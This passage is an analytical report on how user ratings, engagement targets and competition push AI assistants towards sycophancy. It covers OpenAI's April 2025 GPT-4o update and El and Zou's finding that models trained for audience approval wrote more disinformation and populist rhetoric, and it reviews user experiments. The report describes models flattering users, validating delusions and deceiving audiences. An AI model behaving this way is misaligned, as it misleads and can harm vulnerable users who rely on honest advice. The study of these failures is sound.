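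Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger, anxiety and sadness, as well as hostility towards the reader's own political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The researchers could rerank only about 20 posts per person, so a ranking with more posts to choose from might have found friendlier ones about the other side. They also measured reactions to individual posts, not lasting changes in opinion. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram found that ranking did not significantly affect how people felt about political opponents in general over periods of up to three months. Neither the Twitter study nor the Upworthy study varied the number of competitors, so they show what attracts people but not whether more competition would produce more of it. But if users of assistants behave in the same way, a company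 that relied on their stated preferences might end up with a calmer assistant that still blamed the people those users already disliked.

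## How growth targets and user feedback shape an assistant

Twitter's users responded most to posts they did not especially want to see. Companies that sell AI assistants also record both what people do and what they say they like. They use this information to train a model, choose between versions and set targets for their staff, and each of these uses can favor a more agreeable assistant. Most of what the public knows about this process comes from OpenAI, because one of its updates failed so visibly in April 2025 that the company explained what had gone wrong.

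### From a rating to a change in the model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on examples of ideal answers, then adjust it to produce more of the answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

A small change in the balance between these signals can change which answer wins. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the dog's owner asks about her neighbour and the model writes two answers. The careful one scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it. The agreeable one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' liking, the totals are:

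careful answer = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.4 × *w*

agreeable answer = 0.6 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w*

With *w* at 0.2, the careful answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.66. Raising *w* to 0.4 puts the agreeable answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.64. The ranking changes at about 0.29, so a developer who raised the weight past that point for good reasons could make the assistant more sycophantic without noticing.

The new version then goes through several checks. Automated tests measure skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff chat with the model to see whether anything feels wrong, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a launch, but in early 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

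An A/B test can favour sycophancy even if nobody trained the model on ratings, because people may return more often to a version that happens to be more agreeable.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, said the decision was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

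OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. This is often true, but the return rate doesn't distinguish users who come back because the advice helped from those who are now too worried to stop asking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and users' preferences had already shaped it heavily. According to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on their choices. People at the company credited GPT-4o with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

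For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. The update changed how the model used feedback and its memory of earlier chats, and gave it more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

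In the A/B tests, a version that staff called HH did best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language.

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The managers therefore had to weigh good test results against the impressions of a few colleagues. They relied on the test results, and HH reached all users on 25 April.

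Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly raised sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite three employees who said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Either way, people whose job was to judge how the model behaved had doubts before the launch, and the company overruled them.

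Users started complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest and kindest people who had ever lived, and ChatGPT suggested he might be close. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

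OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people get tired of. It would do less to stop an assistant from reinforcing a false suspicion, because a user who never learns that the suspicion is false could remain satisfied for years.

In a fuller account published on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that the update, which was trained partly on users' approval, had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". The company gave no examples or figures and did not mention fear specifically.

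After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also too sycophantic. It kept that version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Many of the cases it describes involved grand ideas more than fear. ChatGPT told one young mother, for example, that she could talk to spirits. But the same false claim can both flatter and alarm a user, as when ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

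### Why the tests missed the problem

Test users liked HH, but the public started mocking it within hours, probably in part because the two groups saw different things. A test user rated answers in her own chats, where praise for her idea might have seemed deserved. After the launch, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. The people who complained were also OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

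This correction may not work as well for fear amplification. People share a compliment for a soggy cereal café because it is funny, and anyone can see that it is absurd. The dog's owner would have less reason to post an assistant's claim that her neighbour looked guilty, and if she did, most readers could not tell whether it was wrong.

A/B tests are also poor at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If a new version made all 70 worse, the average rating would hardly change, and if they also began using ChatGPT every day, their increased use would count as a success.

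OpenAI had some evidence by March 2025 that heavy use could be a bad sign. Its researchers and a team at MIT had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that ChatGPT caused the problems, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. But it suggests a company should not treat more use as proof that users are better off.

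The safety researchers thought of encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team to do this, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm to some users.

### Code Orange and code red

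In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional beliefs more often. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people who had access to it. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily active users before the end of the year.

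This is unusually direct evidence that competition can put pressure on how an assistant treats people, because the head of the product told his staff about the threat from rivals and the safer model's weak appeal in the same message. But OpenAI could have tried to reach the goal without flattery, through faster answers or better search, and the Times does not say which changes resulted from the goal.

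The pressure increased in the following weeks. Google said its Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July (Fortune, 2025). Visits to ChatGPT's website fell to 5.84 billion in November, though that was still more than four times Gemini's total. In early December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to focus on improving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would delay its advertising plans as a result, so at that point keeping users took priority over a new source of income.

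Altman's memo also asked for "better use of user signals" to improve the product, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). These signals include one-click ratings from users, as opposed to evaluations by professionals. An earlier shift towards such ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but it had also increased daily use, which one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

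Just over seven months after the failed update, competition had led OpenAI back to the same kind of training data. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects. He may have been right, because user ratings contain useful information and better safeguards could limit sycophancy. The memo shows what OpenAI wanted to do under pressure, but not whether its later models became more sycophantic.

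### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but so many users objected that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. It announced a second attempt in January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) gave falling use as a reason, saying only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that the company had also struggled to contain the model's potential for harm. By then, a judge had combined 13 lawsuits over suicides and other harms involving ChatGPT users.

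Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1 percent represents about 100,000 people, while the Journal put it at possibly hundreds of thousands. These users were paying at least $20 a month and had to select GPT-4o from a menu for every new chat. The figure therefore counts only the most committed users, and many more people might have used the model if it had still been free and the default.

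Some users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. A man in Arizona credited it with talking him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about its retirement, and some users tried to build their own copies of the model. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, had analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the first attempt to retire the model in August. The Free Press Journal reports that over 33 percent described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent as a companion. People who post in protest are not typical users, but their posts show that some customers will campaign to keep an assistant that makes them feel understood.

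Retiring GPT-4o is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI will do anything for growth, because the model had brought it many users. But by 2026 nearly everyone had moved to newer models, so the company had little to lose. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it now lets users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Warmth doesn't have to make the answers less accurate. For example, a warm assistant could comfort the dog's owner without agreeing that her neighbour is a poisoner.

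### Whether anyone meant to frighten users

No public evidence shows that OpenAI chose to frighten its users, though plenty shows that it felt pressure to please them. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, and its article mentions no target or experiment intended to make people afraid. The staff who objected to HH thought it was too flattering. If OpenAI had wanted anxious users, it would also have had little reason to release a model that challenged delusions.

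This does not clear OpenAI of responsibility, since a company can ignore warnings about harm it does not want. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had tested an earlier model's answers about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found disturbing detail in some of them. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

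Each decision at OpenAI could look harmless to the person who made it. One team added a reward signal, another reported that users liked the result, and a manager set a target for daily use. Investigators would miss this kind of problem if they looked for a person who intended to spread fear.

### Training models to win over an audience

An experiment with much smaller models shows how training on approval can lead models to cast blame without being asked to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 products, candidates or stories and tested them on another 1,024. They explicitly told the models to be truthful.

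The audience was also artificial. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 people with different biographies. In the election task, the model being trained wrote two statements for the same candidate, and the simulated voters chose between them. Training then minimised this quantity:

loss = −log P(winning statement | candidate's biography)

P is the probability that the model would write the winning statement. Raising P from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss from about 2.3 to 1.6, so training to reduce the loss gradually teaches the model to write what the voters chose. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the voters' comments on both statements, which gave it information about why one had won.

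El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version. The paper's abstract pairs Llama's 4.9 percent gain in vote share in the election task with Qwen's increases of 12.5 percent in populist rhetoric and 22.3 percent in disinformation. When Llama made the 4.9-point gain, winning 54.9 percent of contests against its original version, its own populist rhetoric rose by 8.5 percent and its disinformation by 26.2 percent.

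These increases are relative to how common the content was before. The table gives the share of messages containing each kind of harmful content before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
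| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten figures rose. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, even though the posts became more popular. GPT-4o classified messages as harmful or not. El and Zou checked 20 of its classifications in each category and agreed with 18 in every category except harmful encouragement, where they agreed with 16.

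The populist rhetoric is the closest of these to scapegoating, because it presents politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a dangerous enemy. In one example, the model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution before training, and afterward had him accuse the "radical progressive left" of attacking it. The simulated voters had rewarded such messages, and the model wrote more of them.

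But the harmful content does not explain all of the models' success. Llama's trained version won 55.9% of its sales contests, while misrepresentation increased by only 0.3 percentage points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, most of the gain over an even split would have come from something else, perhaps better writing. A company might therefore be able to remove the deception without losing many sales. Qwen's populist rhetoric is more worrying, because it increased by 3.2 points while the model won 53.0% of its contests. The rhetoric could account for that whole 3-point gain, although the experiment does not show that it did.

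Simulated voters cannot show how real ones would behave. They do not have to live under the candidate they choose, and they may prefer a statement just because its style resembles their own. El and Zou point out that real people can also use outside knowledge and punish a model for making things up.

The results also changed when the two researchers described each simulated person only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area. On average, populist rhetoric then increased by 19 percent, election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The increase in populism is therefore more reliable than the increase in election disinformation, at least among simulated voters.

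El and Zou tested one result on people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the simulated result. This suggests that simulated shoppers can be a reasonable guide to what sells. Nobody tested the populist statements on people, so the result does not show that real voters would prefer them.

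The experiment also provides less evidence about competition than the paper's title suggests. Both statements in each training contest came from the same model, and El and Zou did not vary the number of rivals. A company with no competitors could train its assistant the same way. The models addressed a general audience, so the study cannot show how they would have answered one frightened person in a private chat.

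### The rivalry in 2026

OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained customers in coding and business, and was struggling to keep subscribers. In spring 2026, The Next Web wrote that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. OpenAI dismissed *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on its missed targets as clickbait and said its business was "firing on all cylinders".

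CTech's *Code red* describes OpenAI's plan to focus on coding tools and business customers at the expense of consumers, a very different response from Code Orange. Employers have little use for flattery, so the same rivalry that can push a company towards pleasing consumers can also push it towards accuracy in the products it sells to businesses.

Consumers still matter a great deal, partly because of advertising. ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly despite the delay in December, and OpenAI says tens of thousands of advertisers use it. The system that chooses the ads runs separately from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system matches ads to the content of a conversation.

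This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence what ChatGPT tells a user, but the company still has an interest in having people talk to ChatGPT more often. A subscriber pays the same fee however much she chats, but she may cancel if she feels misunderstood.

Agents could add to the pressure in the consumer market. An agent that contacted people unprompted would give its maker a new way to increase daily use, whether through helpful messages, such as a warning about a fraudulent bill, or through unnecessary alarms that make the user check her phone. Agents could also make mistakes more harmful to other people. If the dog's owner had one, it could email her suspicions to the neighbour's landlord before the vet had examined the dog.

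## Whether users prefer assistants that agree with them

Competition between AI companies would favour an agreeable assistant only if users wanted one. Experiments show fairly consistently that people prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that criticises them. There is much less evidence that they want more agreement than today's assistants give, and the broadest experiment suggests they don't. Researchers also disagree about how much harm agreeable assistants do.

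### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence for the worry in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

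The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an assistant over eight rounds. Some talked to an assistant that endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do, and the others to one that disapproved.

On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeable assistant rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received agreeable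 advice.

A friendly tone does not explain these results. In another experiment, the researchers varied tone and agreement separately, and tone made no difference to how people judged the quarrel. The answers that agreed with the user were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If the dog's owner got advice like this, she might never hear an innocent explanation for why her neighbour was standing by the fence.

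The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral assistant. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral answers, but people often took them as agreement. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is not very surprising. They don't show whether people prefer approval to a balanced answer. Participants also only said that they would return, and none had to choose between two products. The conflicts were mild because the researchers wanted to avoid distressing anyone, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025).

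### Conversations about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary model, a second with a version told to validate their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

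*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. But the ordinary model did not significantly change how extreme people's attitudes were, although Rathje and colleagues had expected it to. This exception matters because most people presumably use an assistant without first telling it to validate them.

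People consistently chose the validating chatbot over the questioning one. They also thought the validating chatbot was unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. This weakens the case that rival assistants will correct each other. If the dog's owner consulted two of them, she might trust the one that cast suspicion on her neighbour and dismiss the other as biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots gave people facts about the issue, while others only agreed or disagreed with them. People's attitudes became more extreme because of one-sided facts, but they enjoyed the conversation because the chatbot validated their views. A company might therefore be able to keep much of what users enjoy while giving them facts from both sides.

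### Three weeks of agreement

Finding out whether people get tired of being agreed with takes more than one conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week study of 1,364 people. One group had no assistant. The others each had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with an assistant that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging.

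People with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with either of the other two assistants. They also felt more understood, and increasingly so over the three weeks. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction relies on people tiring of flattery, and these users showed little sign of doing so.

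By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend significantly less time with other people.

Two findings count against the worry. People with the sycophantic assistant were not significantly more certain of their views than people with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic assistant about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral assistant. This second finding is the closest these experiments come to measuring scapegoating, but it may not apply to someone who discusses the same suspicion every evening for a month.

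In the same researchers' choice experiment, the small majority who picked the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The neutral assistant may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers removed any validating or affirming language from its answers. An assistant that told the dog's owner how upsetting this must be, without blaming the neighbour, might have been more popular.

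### Thirty decisions with a biased adviser

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The two economists recruited 1,510 people in the United States, who each did ten of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Earlier researchers had put the 30 tasks together, so the economists could not pick tasks that suited their argument.

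People read a task and said which way they were leaning. In one task, for example, they had $3, could send any part of it to a stranger, and said whether they were inclined to send a little or a lot. They then either decided straight away or first talked to an assistant for up to four minutes. The assistant ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions designed to imitate ChatGPT's usual manner. In a third condition, it also had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning.

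Even the ordinary version was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it. On average, 62 percent of its arguments supported the user's side.

If people had taken this advice at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. Without an assistant, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary assistant lowered the choices of people who leaned towards a high number by 0.113 standard deviations, and raised the choices of people who leaned towards a low one by 0.103:

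change in the gap = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth. In tasks with a correct answer, people also became somewhat more accurate.

The estimates showed narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, though it was at least marginally significant in only 10. The assistant seemed to push people apart in only one task, which was to say how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The results did not clearly differ between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with a right answer and matters of preference.

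Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Of these, 82.3 percent expected the assistant to push people apart, and only 10 percent expected it to bring them together as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann had first asked them whether the assistant would be sycophantic, which they acknowledge could have made the predictions more pessimistic.

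The more sycophantic assistant was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user. It narrowed the gap between people by only 0.033 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The extra sycophancy cancelled out most of the benefit of the advice, but it did not leave people further apart than they would have been with no advice.

### How biased advice could still help

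Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the assistant and allowed for its bias. A simplified version of their theory is:

user's conclusion = honest answer + actual flattery − expected flattery

Suppose someone is selling a car worth £4,000, and an assistant values it at £4,500 to please her. If she expects £500 of flattery, she will subtract it and arrive at £4,000. If the assistant says £5,500 instead, she will conclude that the car is worth £5,000. Even the £4,500 estimate will mislead a seller who expects no flattery.

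This would explain why only the extra sycophancy did damage, and why the choices of people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those of people who used it less. But it is hard to reconcile with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people regarded validating chatbots as unbiased. Participants in the experiments on personal conflicts also often described the agreeable assistant as "objective" or "fair". Perhaps people discount such advice without being able to say so. Conlon and Schwardmann call their evidence on this exploratory.

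The claim that people learned from the assistant has better support. Their choices moved closer together when it gave more objective facts and a larger share of opposing arguments. The balance of arguments mattered more than the flattery. This fits the political experiment in which one-sided facts caused the harm.

However, an assistant can only correct a user if it has relevant information. It can tell her which garden products are poisonous to dogs, but its only information about her neighbour is what she has typed. It could suggest other explanations for his behaviour, but it has no facts that contradict her suspicion. The kind of information that helped people with tax bills and investments may therefore do little for someone wondering whether a particular person means her harm.

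There is some evidence that AI can do more harm in tasks that require people to test their own hunches. In a classic puzzle from 1960, people try to discover a hidden rule, and they tend to test only examples that fit their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) as evidence that using AI may strengthen this confirmation bias.

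### Whether people want more agreement than they get

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable it had been, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They put some of these choices into effect to encourage honest answers. People did not know which version of the chatbot they had used.

| | More sycophantic instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
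|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, on a five-point scale | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, on a five-point scale | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

The more sycophantic version did worse on every measure, but the differences were tiny and the fall in demand was only marginally significant. This is better evidence that people do not prefer extra sycophancy than that they dislike it. Switching to a newer model made several times as much difference. For tasks like these, a company would win more users by improving its model than by making it more agreeable.

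These are averages, and they could hide a minority who want much more validation, such as the users who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary version in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the extreme one. Sycophancy showed no significant trend from 2024 onwards.

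This is good evidence that competition is not steadily making assistants more sycophantic, because competition between the companies intensified over the same period. But the test covers only the first reply to questions about economic decisions, so it could have missed an increase in sycophancy in long or emotional conversations. It would also probably miss a faulty update that a company withdrew within days, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

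The lack of a trend could also mean that companies have already reached the level of agreement users like best, which is how Conlon and Schwardmann interpret their results. Companies would then have no competitive reason to make their assistants more sycophantic, but a company that made its assistant less sycophantic could lose users. The experiment cannot test this because it did not include an assistant that was less sycophantic than usual.

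*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of the same model. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still gave the right one 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the version with no special instructions and 9 percent for the more sycophantic of the other two.

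When 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with different versions of an assistant, the accurate version was the least popular. People rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of five on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, but with only about 50 people using each version, the study could have missed a small difference.

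These ratings fit the theory that companies have already found the level users like. They also suggest that an assistant could become less popular with users if a company made it more accurate, at least if the company did so clumsily. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to the way the assistant expressed it. If people objected to the way it was expressed, a company could solve the problem by teaching its assistant to disagree more kindly.

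Too much validation can also reduce users' trust in an assistant. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each with an answer at one of five levels, from critical to gushing. As the answers became more validating, trust in the assistant and ratings of its competence rose and then fell. However, the participants judged answers to somebody else's problem, and people may notice flattery less easily when it is about them.

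Some users notice when an assistant is sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users had tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas or by asking the same question in two different ways. Others had put a question to Claude or Gemini and received criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. In those cases competition worked as it should, because users could detect the flattery by comparing ChatGPT's answer with a rival's.

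Many of these users found flattery irritating, and some lost trust in ChatGPT. One person with health anxiety complained that it supplied figures about illnesses without question, which left them stuck in a cycle of worry. But Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirmation and valued it. The researchers searched for posts about sycophancy, so their sample doesn't measure how common either reaction is.

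People do not always reject flattery when they notice it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which people rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even when they knew the praise was insincere.

### Why the experiments reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the agreeable assistant with.

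| Study | Subject | Agreeable assistant compared with | Effect on people's views or choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | A disapproving assistant | More sure they were right, less willing to make amends |
| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | A chat about pets | More extreme when told to validate, no significant change with the ordinary model |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Personal advice | A neutral assistant | No significant difference in certainty |
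| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | No assistant | Opposing choices moved closer together |

An experiment that compares an agreeable assistant only with a critical one can find a difference between them even if the agreeable one changes nothing. Suppose people who talk to nobody about a quarrel rate themselves 5 out of 7 for being in the right. If an agreeable assistant leaves that rating at 5 and a critical one lowers it to 4, the experiment will find a difference of one point. In the political experiments, the validating and questioning chatbots differed by almost five percentage points in their effect on extremity, and nearly half of that difference came from the questioning chatbot making people more moderate.

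Cheng and colleagues may therefore have partly measured how much a critical adviser helps. Their result would still matter, because a user who gets flattery when she could have had honest advice is worse off than she could have been. But the result does not show that she would have been better off without an assistant.

The studies also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions, many with real money at stake, while the other researchers mostly asked people about their attitudes and intentions, which may not predict their behaviour. For example, someone might tell a researcher that she was completely in the right and still apologise to her sister the next day.

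Repetition could matter too. Participants in the economic experiment discussed each decision once, for a few minutes, but a frightened person may return to the same worry many times. The three-week study came closer to this, but its participants discussed various topics and the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

The subject probably matters too. It is easier to change your mind about how to invest a few dollars than to accept that you treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann write that sycophancy might have stronger effects on matters tied to people's identity, such as politics and conflict between groups.

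### What would test fear and blame

The economic tasks did not involve dread or persecution, such as a suspicion that a neighbour is poisoning a pet. The nearest tasks were games about cooperating with a stranger for small sums. The experiments on personal conflicts are closer because they involve a second person, but they were about whether the user had behaved badly, not whether the user was in danger.

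A direct test could use a game in which money sometimes disappears from a player's account, either because another player stole it or because of a computer error. Only the researchers would know which had happened. The player would have a suspect and a few ambiguous clues. Some players would decide alone. Others would first talk to an ordinary assistant, one that confirmed their suspicion, or one that acknowledged their loss and went through the clues with them. Each player could then pay to have the suspect fined. Fines on innocent players would measure scapegoating, and fines on thieves would show whether the assistant that went through the clues had also talked people out of correct suspicions.

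To measure demand, the researchers would tell half the players who had really taken the money, then let all the players pick an assistant for the next round. If the informed players abandoned the assistant that had misled them, companies would have a reason to be accurate wherever users eventually learn the truth. If they stayed with it, the case that competition could reward amplifying users' fears would be much stronger.

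None of the experiments so far varied the number of competitors. Researchers could do this by running the game with one supplier providing all the assistants in some groups and two rival suppliers in others. Each supplier would earn money for every round in which somebody used its assistant, and could adjust how readily the assistant confirmed suspicions. If the theory is right, assistants would confirm more suspicions, and more innocent people would be fined, in the groups with two suppliers.

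Losing a few dollars is not very frightening, so researchers would also need to study people who already have a real fear. Giving them an assistant designed to worsen that fear would be unethical, but researchers could compare ordinary assistants with more careful ones and follow the users for several months.

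## How assistants respond to frightened or suspicious users

Researchers cannot ethically make a frightened person's fear worse, so most evidence about such people comes from records of real conversations. Many of these records involve delusions, which are false beliefs that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against them. A person with a persecutory delusion believes that others are spying on them, plotting against them or trying to harm them. The dog's owner has only a suspicion, which might be correct. Studies of delusions therefore show how badly an assistant can go wrong, but they are a weaker guide to how it handles everyday worries.

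### How a suspicion grows over a long conversation

An assistant usually hears only the user's side of the story. If the dog's owner writes that her neighbour keeps watching her house, the assistant may start discussing why he is watching, and then neither of them questions whether he is.

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it tells a user that her neighbour's behaviour is worrying, its later replies will be based partly on that statement. The user now has what looks like a second opinion. She may look for more signs and report them to the assistant, and it may agree again.

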